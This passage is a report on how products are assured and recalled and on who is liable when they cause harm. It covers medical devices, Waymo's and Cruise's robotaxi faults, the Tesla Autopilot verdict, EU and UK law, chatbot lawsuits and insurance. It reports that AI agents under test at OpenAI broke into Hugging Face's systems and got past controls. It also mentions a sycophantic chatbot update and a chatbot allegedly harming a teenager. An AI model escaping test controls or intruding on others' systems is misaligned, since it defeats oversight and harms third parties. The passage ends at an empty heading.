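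Zietsman explains that an applicant who wants to reuse the tool on another project can keep the old qualification if the tool, its requirements and its surroundings are all the same. If only the surroundings have changed, perhaps because the tool runs on a different computer, the applicant must show that the new surroundings are equivalent to the old and that the tool's requirements still apply. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must work out which earlier evidence the change affects and produce that evidence again. The size of the change doesn't matter, so a one-line edit to how the tool counts untested statements may matter more than a complete redesign of its menus.

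In aviation, the old evidence is assumed not to count after a change unless the applicant proves otherwise. A medical device maker, by contrast, can file a note and release a change if it finds no reason to submit a new application. The aviation rule is safer when people misjudge which changes matter, but it would be expensive for a product that changes every week.

### From the first report to a recall

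Some faults will get past all these checks. Suppose an infusion pump in an American hospital gives a patient a fatal overdose. The hospital has 10 working days to report the death to the FDA and the maker. The maker usually has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. If it must act urgently to protect the public, it has only five working days. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, which anyone can search for similar cases.

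The maker then investigates. If the pump is at fault, the maker usually starts a recall itself, telling hospitals to return, repair or stop using the pump. The FDA can order a recall if the danger is serious and the maker refuses. The rules on changes still apply during a recall, so the maker may need a new 510(k) clearance if the repair alters the pump instead of restoring its cleared specification.

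A carmaker has five working days to notify NHTSA after deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect, so a slow decision can delay the whole process. Makers also regularly send NHTSA figures on deaths, injuries and complaints, and drivers can complain to it directly. If NHTSA staff see a pattern, they open a preliminary evaluation, follow it with a fuller engineering analysis if the concern remains, and can eventually order a recall. They can also open a "recall query" to check whether an earlier repair worked.

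For automated vehicles, NHTSA added a standing order in 2021 that requires companies to report crashes. The table compares the version that took effect in June 2025 with the rules for medical devices.

| | Automated vehicle crashes | Medical device events |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that make or operate the vehicles | Makers, importers and hospitals |
| What they report | Crashes above a set severity, if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash | Deaths and serious injuries that the device may have helped cause, and some malfunctions |
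| When | Within five days for the most serious, monthly for others | Usually 30 days for makers and 10 working days for hospitals |
| Must someone suspect the product? | No | Yes |
| Must they report how much people use it? | No | No |

The order requires companies to report a crash whatever its cause, which leaves less doubt about whether to report. With medical devices, a doctor may never learn that a program overlooked a tumour, and a nurse may blame a colleague for a wrong dose that a device gave. In 1986 Congress's auditors estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. The law has since required hospitals to report, but this still depends on someone suspecting the device.

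Even if every problem were reported, the reports would not show how often problems occur per use. If one pump has 50 reports from five million uses and another has 10 from 100,000, the second has problems ten times as often, but the database shows only the report counts. Robotaxi crash reports have the same weakness unless the operator publishes its mileage, as Waymo does.

The crash order also misses dangerous driving that ends without a crash. A school district in Austin documented 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo found no collisions caused by the fault that led to its later recall, so the order would not have revealed the fault.

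### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over. The pedestrian was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions, but in this one it caused further injuries.

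Cruise staff met California's DMV the next day and played a video, but did not tell the officials about the dragging. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, which Cruise disputed. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the whole video. The lawyers also found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

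On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

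Cruise estimated that, without the repair, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To have a 95% chance of seeing one such crash in testing, its cars would have needed to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles. They had driven about five million miles without a driver. Regulators therefore had to learn about a fault this rare from actual use, and the company held the video and data they needed.

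### A fault that arrived in an update

When a carmaker recalls a faulty airbag, owners have to take their cars to a dealer, and some never do. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update them all itself. That makes repairs quicker, but an update can also introduce a new fault across the whole fleet.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the school bus problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, an older feature meant to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of buses sometimes treated a stopped school bus as a vehicle the car was blocking, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this before the release.

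Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. The company sent a software fix to 3,067 cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. It decided to call this a recall only on 2 December, after every car had the fix. In such cases, a recall mainly gives regulators and the public a dated account of what went wrong.

The quick repair may not have worked. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations it knew of happened after Waymo said the repair was complete.

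### Waymo loses the freeways

Waymo's freeway problem followed a similar course. Dates up to June come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo also filed with NHTSA.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed freeway lanes |
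| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins returning to freeways; all the cars have the repair by 29 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two new recalls |

The DMV barred Waymo from California freeways after three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November and, the next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including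 LA* (2026). Waymo then withdrew from freeways in every state. Unlike Cruise, it kept its service on city streets, because the DMV could limit the restriction to freeways, where the incidents happened.

Each of Waymo's two new recalls appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns officers directing traffic by hand and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then blocked the officer from view (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

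The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents. At the end of November it still had no permanent repair, so its remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. It had also restricted its service in the spring, when NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service while engineers worked on the software, and NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy. A company can narrow the operational design domain in this way within hours, long before it understands the fault.

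Before Waymo's fleet returns to freeways, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timetable. Ordinary driving would provide that proof slowly. There were 11 incidents in 40 days, or about one every 3.6 days, so even if a repair did nothing, there would be a 5% chance of going 11 days without one. That assumes the incidents were independent, although three happened on the same day and may have had a common cause. It also assumes the whole fleet is back on freeways. Waymo is still testing there with trained people behind the wheel, but if those cars cover 1% of the fleet's former freeway mileage, collecting the same evidence would take about three years. The company will have to rely mostly on simulations and staged lane closures, and it presumably tested the June repair the same way.

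## Who pays when a product causes harm?

A recall protects future users but does not compensate people the product has already hurt. They usually have to claim compensation from the maker. The prospect of these claims gives makers a reason to test before release, but that reason is strong only if victims can prove their case and the maker can pay.

### Carelessness and defects

A victim who sues for negligence must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Under his formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm times the size of the harm.

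Strict liability, which American courts began applying widely to products in the 1960s, requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. American law recognises three kinds of defect, which the infusion pump can illustrate:

- A manufacturing defect makes one unit different from its design. The limiter in a single pump might have a cracked spring. The maker is liable even if its inspections were excellent.
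- A design defect makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. The maker might have left out the limiter altogether.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. The manual might not mention that the drug comes in two strengths.

Every copy of a program is the same, so a software bug usually looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect such as a cracked spring. In many states, the victim of a design defect must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative, which makes strict liability for designs quite similar to negligence. For an AI model, it may be hard to say what the alternative was, because engineers can't simply remove one bad behavior and leave the rest unchanged. Sometimes an earlier version can serve as the alternative. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update after several days and went back to the previous model, so someone harmed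 by the update could argue that a safer design already existed.

### Is a safer design worth its cost?

Suppose a company sells 100,000 pumps without a limiter, and nurses' mistakes lead to ten fatal overdoses over the pumps' lifetime. A limiter would have prevented nine of them. If the court values each death at $5 million, the limiter would have prevented $45 million of harm, or $450 per pump. If the limiter costs $40 per pump, leaving it out is a design defect. If it costs $600, the design passes this test despite the ten deaths.

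The calculation also counts any harm the limiter does. If two patients die because it stops doctors from giving a large dose quickly in an emergency, the limiter saves seven lives overall and the benefit falls to $350 per pump.

Manufacturers take a legal risk when they write down how the cost of a safety measure compares with the harm it would prevent. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors over a car fire, after seeing a 1973 memo in which an engineer estimated the cost of deaths in such fires at about $2.40 per car. A judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion. The jurors may well have thought that GM put too low a value on lives. But if juries punish any company that does the calculation, engineers will avoid recording the comparison the law expects them to make.

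### What the threat of damages buys

Now suppose the pump's maker thinks there is a 20% chance that the software has a hidden fault that would kill ten patients. Further tests would cost $4 million and would find the fault, if it exists, 90% of the time. The tests would therefore prevent an expected $9 million of harm (0.2 × 0.9 × $50 million). They are worth doing, but whether the maker gains from them depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for.

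| If the deaths happen | Damages the tests save the maker, on average | Do the tests pay for themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Every family claims and wins | $9 million | Yes |
| Only one family in three can trace the death to the pump | $3 million | No |
| The maker has only $10 million to pay with | $1.8 million | No |
| Only the hospital that bought the pump may sue, for its own losses | Very little | No |

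Harm is hard to trace to a product when the same harm has other common causes. Outside a trial, heart attacks among people taking torcetrapib would have looked like ordinary heart attacks. Courts can correct for untraced harm by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation. If one family in three wins and each winner gets three times its loss, the maker again expects to save $9 million by testing.

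Punitive damages don't help if the maker can't pay them. A start-up with $10 million loses the same amount whether its product kills ten people or a thousand. Compulsory insurance can help, provided the insurer charges careless companies more.

The last row describes older law, under which courts generally let people sue over a faulty product only if they had a contract with its maker. In 1916 New York's highest court allowed a driver to sue Buick over a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer. People injured by a product can now usually sue its maker without a contract, but recovering purely financial losses remains much harder. Delta Air Lines says the CrowdStrike failure cost it about $500 million. CrowdStrike has argued that their contract limits its liability to single-digit millions, and Delta's passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike.

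### Does approval protect the maker?

Most injury claims in the United States are made under state law, which federal law can override. This rule is called preemption, and a maker may be able to use it to block a claim. Whether it applies depends on the kind of product and how the regulator let it onto the market.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a woman sue over a failed pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route. The agency had found the device equivalent to one already on sale but had not required a particular design. The court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on premarket approval.

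*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A balloon catheter that had been through premarket approval burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The maker had to build the catheter almost exactly as the FDA had approved it. A jury that required a safer design would be adding a state requirement to the federal one, which Congress had forbidden in a 1976 law on devices. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements, for example by building a device that differed from the approved design.

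Nearly all AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, so under *Lohr* their makers can usually still be sued. A company that paid for a full premarket review would face fewer claims. That rewards choosing the more demanding route, but probably not enough to justify the cost of a large trial.

Congress wrote no similar ban for prescription drugs. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician sued the maker of an anti-nausea drug after a clinician injected it in a dangerous way and she lost part of her arm. The drug's FDA-approved label warned of the danger but did not rule out that method. The Supreme Court allowed her claim because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. Two years later, the court blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs, who must copy the original brand's label. A patient's right to compensation can therefore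 depend on which version the pharmacist supplied, and about nine in ten American prescriptions are for generics.

Under federal law, meeting a safety standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability, but the courts have made a narrow exception. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had an airbag, because the government had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints while the technology spread. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated driving system drives, so its maker has little basis for arguing that federal policy blocks a claim.

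### Should approval end the matter?

The argument for shielding makers from lawsuits is that regulators consider the whole population, while a jury sees one injured person and none of the patients a drug has saved. If juries in 50 states can each demand a different warning, makers may stop selling a useful product, or add so many warnings that doctors stop reading them. Lawsuits drove several vaccine makers out of the American market in the 1980s. Congress then largely protected the rest from being sued and set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault.

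Opponents reply that a regulator decides once, on the evidence available before sale, while the maker keeps learning about the product for years. In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court observed that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits can uncover hazards it has missed. A company also has less reason to look for new dangers if approval has ended its liability. And if the maker is protected from lawsuits and no fund compensates injured people, they have to pay for a risk that society accepted on their behalf.

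A liability shield is therefore easier to justify when the regulator has examined the actual design in depth, keeps receiving evidence and can act on it, and when victims can get compensation elsewhere. An AI developer's safety case that no regulator has read would meet none of these conditions. Even a thorough review would justify a shield only for the version reviewed, which may be out of date within weeks.

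### Europe's new product liability law

The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that the European Union has had strict product liability since 1985 and updated its rules in 2024. The new rules, Directive 2024/2853, cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It was disputed whether the old rules applied to software. The new rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

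A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product may change if it keeps learning after it is sold. Victims can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data.

Suppose a hospital in Lyon buys the program that detects brain bleeds. A year later, the company sends out an update, and the new version misses a bleed that the original would have found. Under the old rules, the company could argue that the program had no defect when it went on sale. Under the new rules, this defence fails if the defect came from an update within the company's control, or from the company's failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, such as a security fix.

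The patient still has to show that the program was defective and caused the injury, but the evidence is on the company's computers. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

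Another presumption may matter more for AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company has to rebut the presumption. This is much easier for a company that kept records of how it tested each version, so the rule gives companies a reason to keep the kind of documentation that goes into a safety case.

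The directive also keeps a defence for makers if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit it. An AI developer that knew about the general danger and released the model anyway seems to have a weak case for this defence, even if it argues that nobody can predict everything a new model will do. This is because the defence depends on what could have been discovered, not on what the company tested.

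Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, victims suing a private company must rely on existing national law until parliament acts, although judges must interpret that law in line with the directive where the law's wording allows. Products already on the market at the deadline stay under the old rules. Software makers can't rely on an early release date for long, because a substantial update after the deadline can count as a new product.

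### A Tesla driver reaches for his phone

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

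Neither victim was a party to the contract between Tesla and its customer. Benavides' family and Angulo claimed defects in design, manufacture and warnings, as well as negligent misrepresentation, according to a pretrial order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* describes two main arguments about the design: that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. In engineering terms, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had not enforced the operational design domain or controlled a foreseeable misuse.

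Tesla argued that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, and that it had no duty to warn. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial.

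Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Groups representing American business, insurers and technology companies support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation. If the limit applies to Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, it would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

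By the logic of the pump example, Tesla's total bill of 5.7 times its share of the compensation would be about right if one in six similar victims recovered their losses. With the limit, the lower bill would be about right if one in four did. Nobody knows the real proportion, and the jury was asked to punish bad conduct, not to estimate that proportion. The verdict shows that a maker can't assume a distracted driver will take all the blame.

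### Britain moves responsibility to a company

Dividing blame becomes harder when the driver is allowed to stop watching the road. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this in advance by requiring each self-driving vehicle to have an authorised company, usually the carmaker or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. The government aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

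The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While the authorised feature is driving, that person can't be prosecuted for offences arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding or going through a red light. The regulator can instead fine the company, require changes or withdraw its authorisation. The user must still insure the car, make sure children wear seat belts and take back control when the car signals them to. If nobody aboard is in charge, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator takes on the duties of running the service.

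The company and its senior managers can commit a crime by giving the regulator false safety information or leaving out something important. An omission like Cruise's failure to mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian would count if it was deliberate or careless enough to meet the legal test.

A separate law from 2018 covers compensation. If an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the maker. An injured cyclist doesn't have to prove what went wrong in the software. That dispute is left to the insurer and the maker, which can both afford experts. The law wouldn't have helped McGee, because it doesn't count a system as self-driving if a person has to watch the road.

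### Is a chatbot a product?

American strict liability applies to products, and courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. She alleged that the app's human-like characters had drawn him into sexualised conversations and contributed to his death. The company argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech.

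In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in the conversations. The alleged design flaws included the lack of age checks, a way to report problems and a setting to exclude indecent content. She was also not prepared to treat the model's output as speech at that stage. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as an extension of earlier decisions that let people sue social media companies over design features.

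The line between design and content is clearer for an age check than for a model's training. If a developer trains a model to sound affectionate and it then tells a teenager something harmful, its words are both content and the result of a design choice. The EU directive has a similar difficulty, because it covers software but not information.

The judge also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google helped integrate its technology into the app. The ruling is relevant to companies that supply general-purpose models to other developers, although the involvement Garcia alleged was unusually close.

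At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. No jury ever tested the allegations. Google and Character.AI settled several such cases in principle in January 2026, without disclosing terms or admitting liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, and the settlement left open whether he was right. While the lawsuits were pending, Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chats in October 2025.

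### States sue OpenAI

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 for strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the suit alleges that the company knew ChatGPT was dangerous, including to children. A month later, the same attorney general asked the appeals court to overturn the Tesla verdict.

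California's suit of 16 November 2026 concerns OpenAI's conduct while testing models rather than a product it sold. It followed a July incident in which AI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public.

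California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance (interfering with rights that a community shares). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models got past controls in July, and says it has since isolated its tests better and added monitoring. No court has ruled on the allegations.

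California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents as one violation, the total would be about $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each person misled as a violation, the total could be enormous. The state also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and orders to stop the conduct. The orders could do more than the penalties to change how the company tests its models. If the court accepts the nuisance claim, AI developers could be liable for unsafe testing even if they never release the model.

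### What insurers will cover

Most companies pass part of these risks to insurers. A traditional liability policy might cover an injury caused by AI because it doesn't mention AI. Insurers are now removing that uncertainty. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add the insurance data company Verisk's standard clauses excluding injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

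Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered policies that pay if a system performs worse than its maker promised. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for losses caused by mistakes made by chatbots and other AI tools. Such insurers test the system or examine its developer's tests before setting a price, so a company with poor evidence may pay more or get no cover. Many American states, including Florida and California, restrict insurance against punitive damages for a company's own misconduct, so insured companies may still have to pay those damages themselves.

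Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of millions of crashes, and one driver's crash rarely causes another's. For AI, they have fewer records and face more risk of simultaneous losses. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $140 million. If all the companies depend on the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault that hits all of them, the insurer still pays an average of $100 million a year, but it owes $10 billion in any year the fault occurs.

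## Does assurance before release save lives, and what does it cost?

When a maker finds a fatal fault in testing and fixes it, nobody can say which customers would otherwise have died. The harm from waiting is also hard to see, because a patient who dies while a useful drug is still in trials looks like any other patient who died of the disease.

We can sometimes see the effect of holding back a product by looking at countries that allowed it. The FDA held back thalidomide while it was on sale in West Germany, Britain and many other countries. About 10,000 babies worldwide were born with injuries from the drug, very few of them in the United States. This is strong evidence that the FDA's decision was right, but it isn't evidence for the stricter drug law that followed. Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the FDA kept thalidomide off the market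 under the old law.

Comparing strictly reviewed products with others in the same country can mislead, because regulators review the riskiest products most strictly. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices that reached the American market from 2008 to 2017. By the end of 2019, makers had recalled 27.1% of the devices with premarket approval, but only 10.7% of those cleared through the lighter 510(k) route. After adjusting for time on the market, the approved devices had 2.7 times the rate of recall and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls. This doesn't show that stricter review makes devices worse, because devices that need premarket approval, such as pacemakers, tend to be riskier to begin with than those that don't, such as powered wheelchairs.

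Several earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion, mostly by counting recalls without adjusting for how many devices had come through each route. About 97% of recalled devices had come through the 510(k) route, but so had 99% of all devices.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). After adjustment for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020, the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

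They also found that 43% of the 182 recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Those events involved 60 devices. Some devices had several recalls, and a single recall notice covering three devices counted as three events. About 3.4% of AI devices had a first recall within a year, and 8.2% within five years. Dubin's team found that 12.6% of all 510(k) devices were recalled within nine years, so AI devices don't seem unusually prone to recall.

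*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43 (4.8%).

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Unclear from public documents | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The two counts differ partly because of timing. Ren's team took its recall count from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), the analysis described earlier of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. The other count covers 47 more devices and about three more months, which seems too little to explain its 17 additional recalled devices. The teams probably also matched recalls to devices differently.

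The main statistical result is much weaker evidence for a benefit from clinical studies than the table seems to provide. Ren and colleagues calculated a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly two groups of devices are recalled. For devices whose documents were unclear about whether there had been a study, compared with devices that had one, they estimated a ratio of 1.39. The 95% interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with anything from a 16% lower rate of recall to three and a half times the rate. Their abstract nevertheless says that the devices with unclear documents "had a higher hazard of recall". The researchers counted a result as evidence of higher risk if there was at least an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, which is a low bar when a model tests more than 30 characteristics. The ratio also does not measure the risk for devices known to have had no study.

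The estimate is smaller than the raw gap partly because the method shrinks uncertain effects. It also adjusts for whether a device includes hardware, which Lee's team did not do. Makers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of the software-only devices. A study of how well an AI scanner finds tumours won't reveal that one of its parts overheats.

But Ren's team also adjusted for problems reported after sale, which may have hidden part of the effect of poor testing on recalls. If poor testing lets a fault through, the fault leads to reports and the reports lead to a recall, so adjusting for the reports removes some of that effect.

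Neither paper shows that requiring clinical studies would have prevented the recalls, since companies that run such studies may be more careful in other ways. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a recall can be a minor software correction, and a company that looks hard for faults may issue more recalls.

### When the FDA relaxed its rules

Researchers can learn more when a regulator changes the rules for some products but not for similar ones. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with types that stayed in their class or moved later.

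After the FDA moved types of medical device from class III to class II, a change that usually replaces premarket approval with the 510(k) route, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315%. Serious adverse events also rose, but that increase could have been due to chance. After devices moved from class II to class I, where most need no review, serious adverse events fell.

Rogers attributes part of this fall to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given makers some legal protection, which they lost when their devices moved to class I. Safety improved mainly at large firms, which couldn't escape damages by going bankrupt.

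These results apply to established devices whose makers already know how they can fail. Rogers found that relaxing review early in a technology's life can increase risk. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* describes the adverse-event results for the move out of class III as somewhat noisy, with "mixed signs", so a moderate increase in harm remains possible.

Rogers also cites a 2010 survey in which 204 mostly young companies reported spending an average of $24 million on FDA-related work for a 510(k) device and $75 million for one needing premarket approval. The companies had a reason to give high figures. But even a tenth of $24 million would be many times the FDA's fee, so most of the cost comes from producing the evidence.

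### Drugs that came late or not at all

Peltzman, an economist, studied the 1962 law that made companies prove a new drug works. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He built a statistical model of drug introductions before the law, based mainly on the size of the drug market, and used it to estimate that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the law. He therefore attributed the whole difference to the law.

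He then estimated how much buyers had gained from new drugs before 1962, and found that the benefits lost were much larger than the money saved on drugs that didn't work. The net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

Economists have argued about this estimate since McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same journal. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model explains that fall by market changes, but it is based on only 15 years of data. Companies may also have used up the easier discoveries, or become more cautious after thalidomide regardless of the law. A comparison with Britain partly answers these objections. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

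A more serious limitation is that the paper leaves out the law's effect on drug safety, which Peltzman treated separately. It compares useful drugs lost with money wasted on useless ones, so it can't show whether the law increased or reduced deaths overall.

Faster drug review at the FDA seems to have been worthwhile overall. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines, and typical review times fell from about two years to about one. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost, even if faster review was to blame for every drug later withdrawn as unsafe. But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn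 later for safety reasons, which suggests that rushing at the end was risky.

A new drug typically takes seven years or more from its first human trial to approval, and the FDA's review accounts for only about one of those years. Hiring more reviewers can therefore save months, but saving years would require shorter, smaller or overlapping trials, which provide less evidence unless researchers find better ways to run them.

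Europe's stricter device rules show that a certification backlog can also hurt patients. From 2021, makers needed new certificates even for devices that had been on sale for years, and the notified bodies that issue them couldn't keep up. By October 2022 these bodies had received about 8,000 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates. Doctors warned that specialised products, such as catheters for newborns with heart defects, were disappearing because sales were too small to pay for recertification. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Nobody has a reliable count of patients harmed by these shortages. Much of the evidence comes from surveys of makers, who want looser rules and also drop old products for commercial reasons.

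### Would earlier driverless cars save lives?

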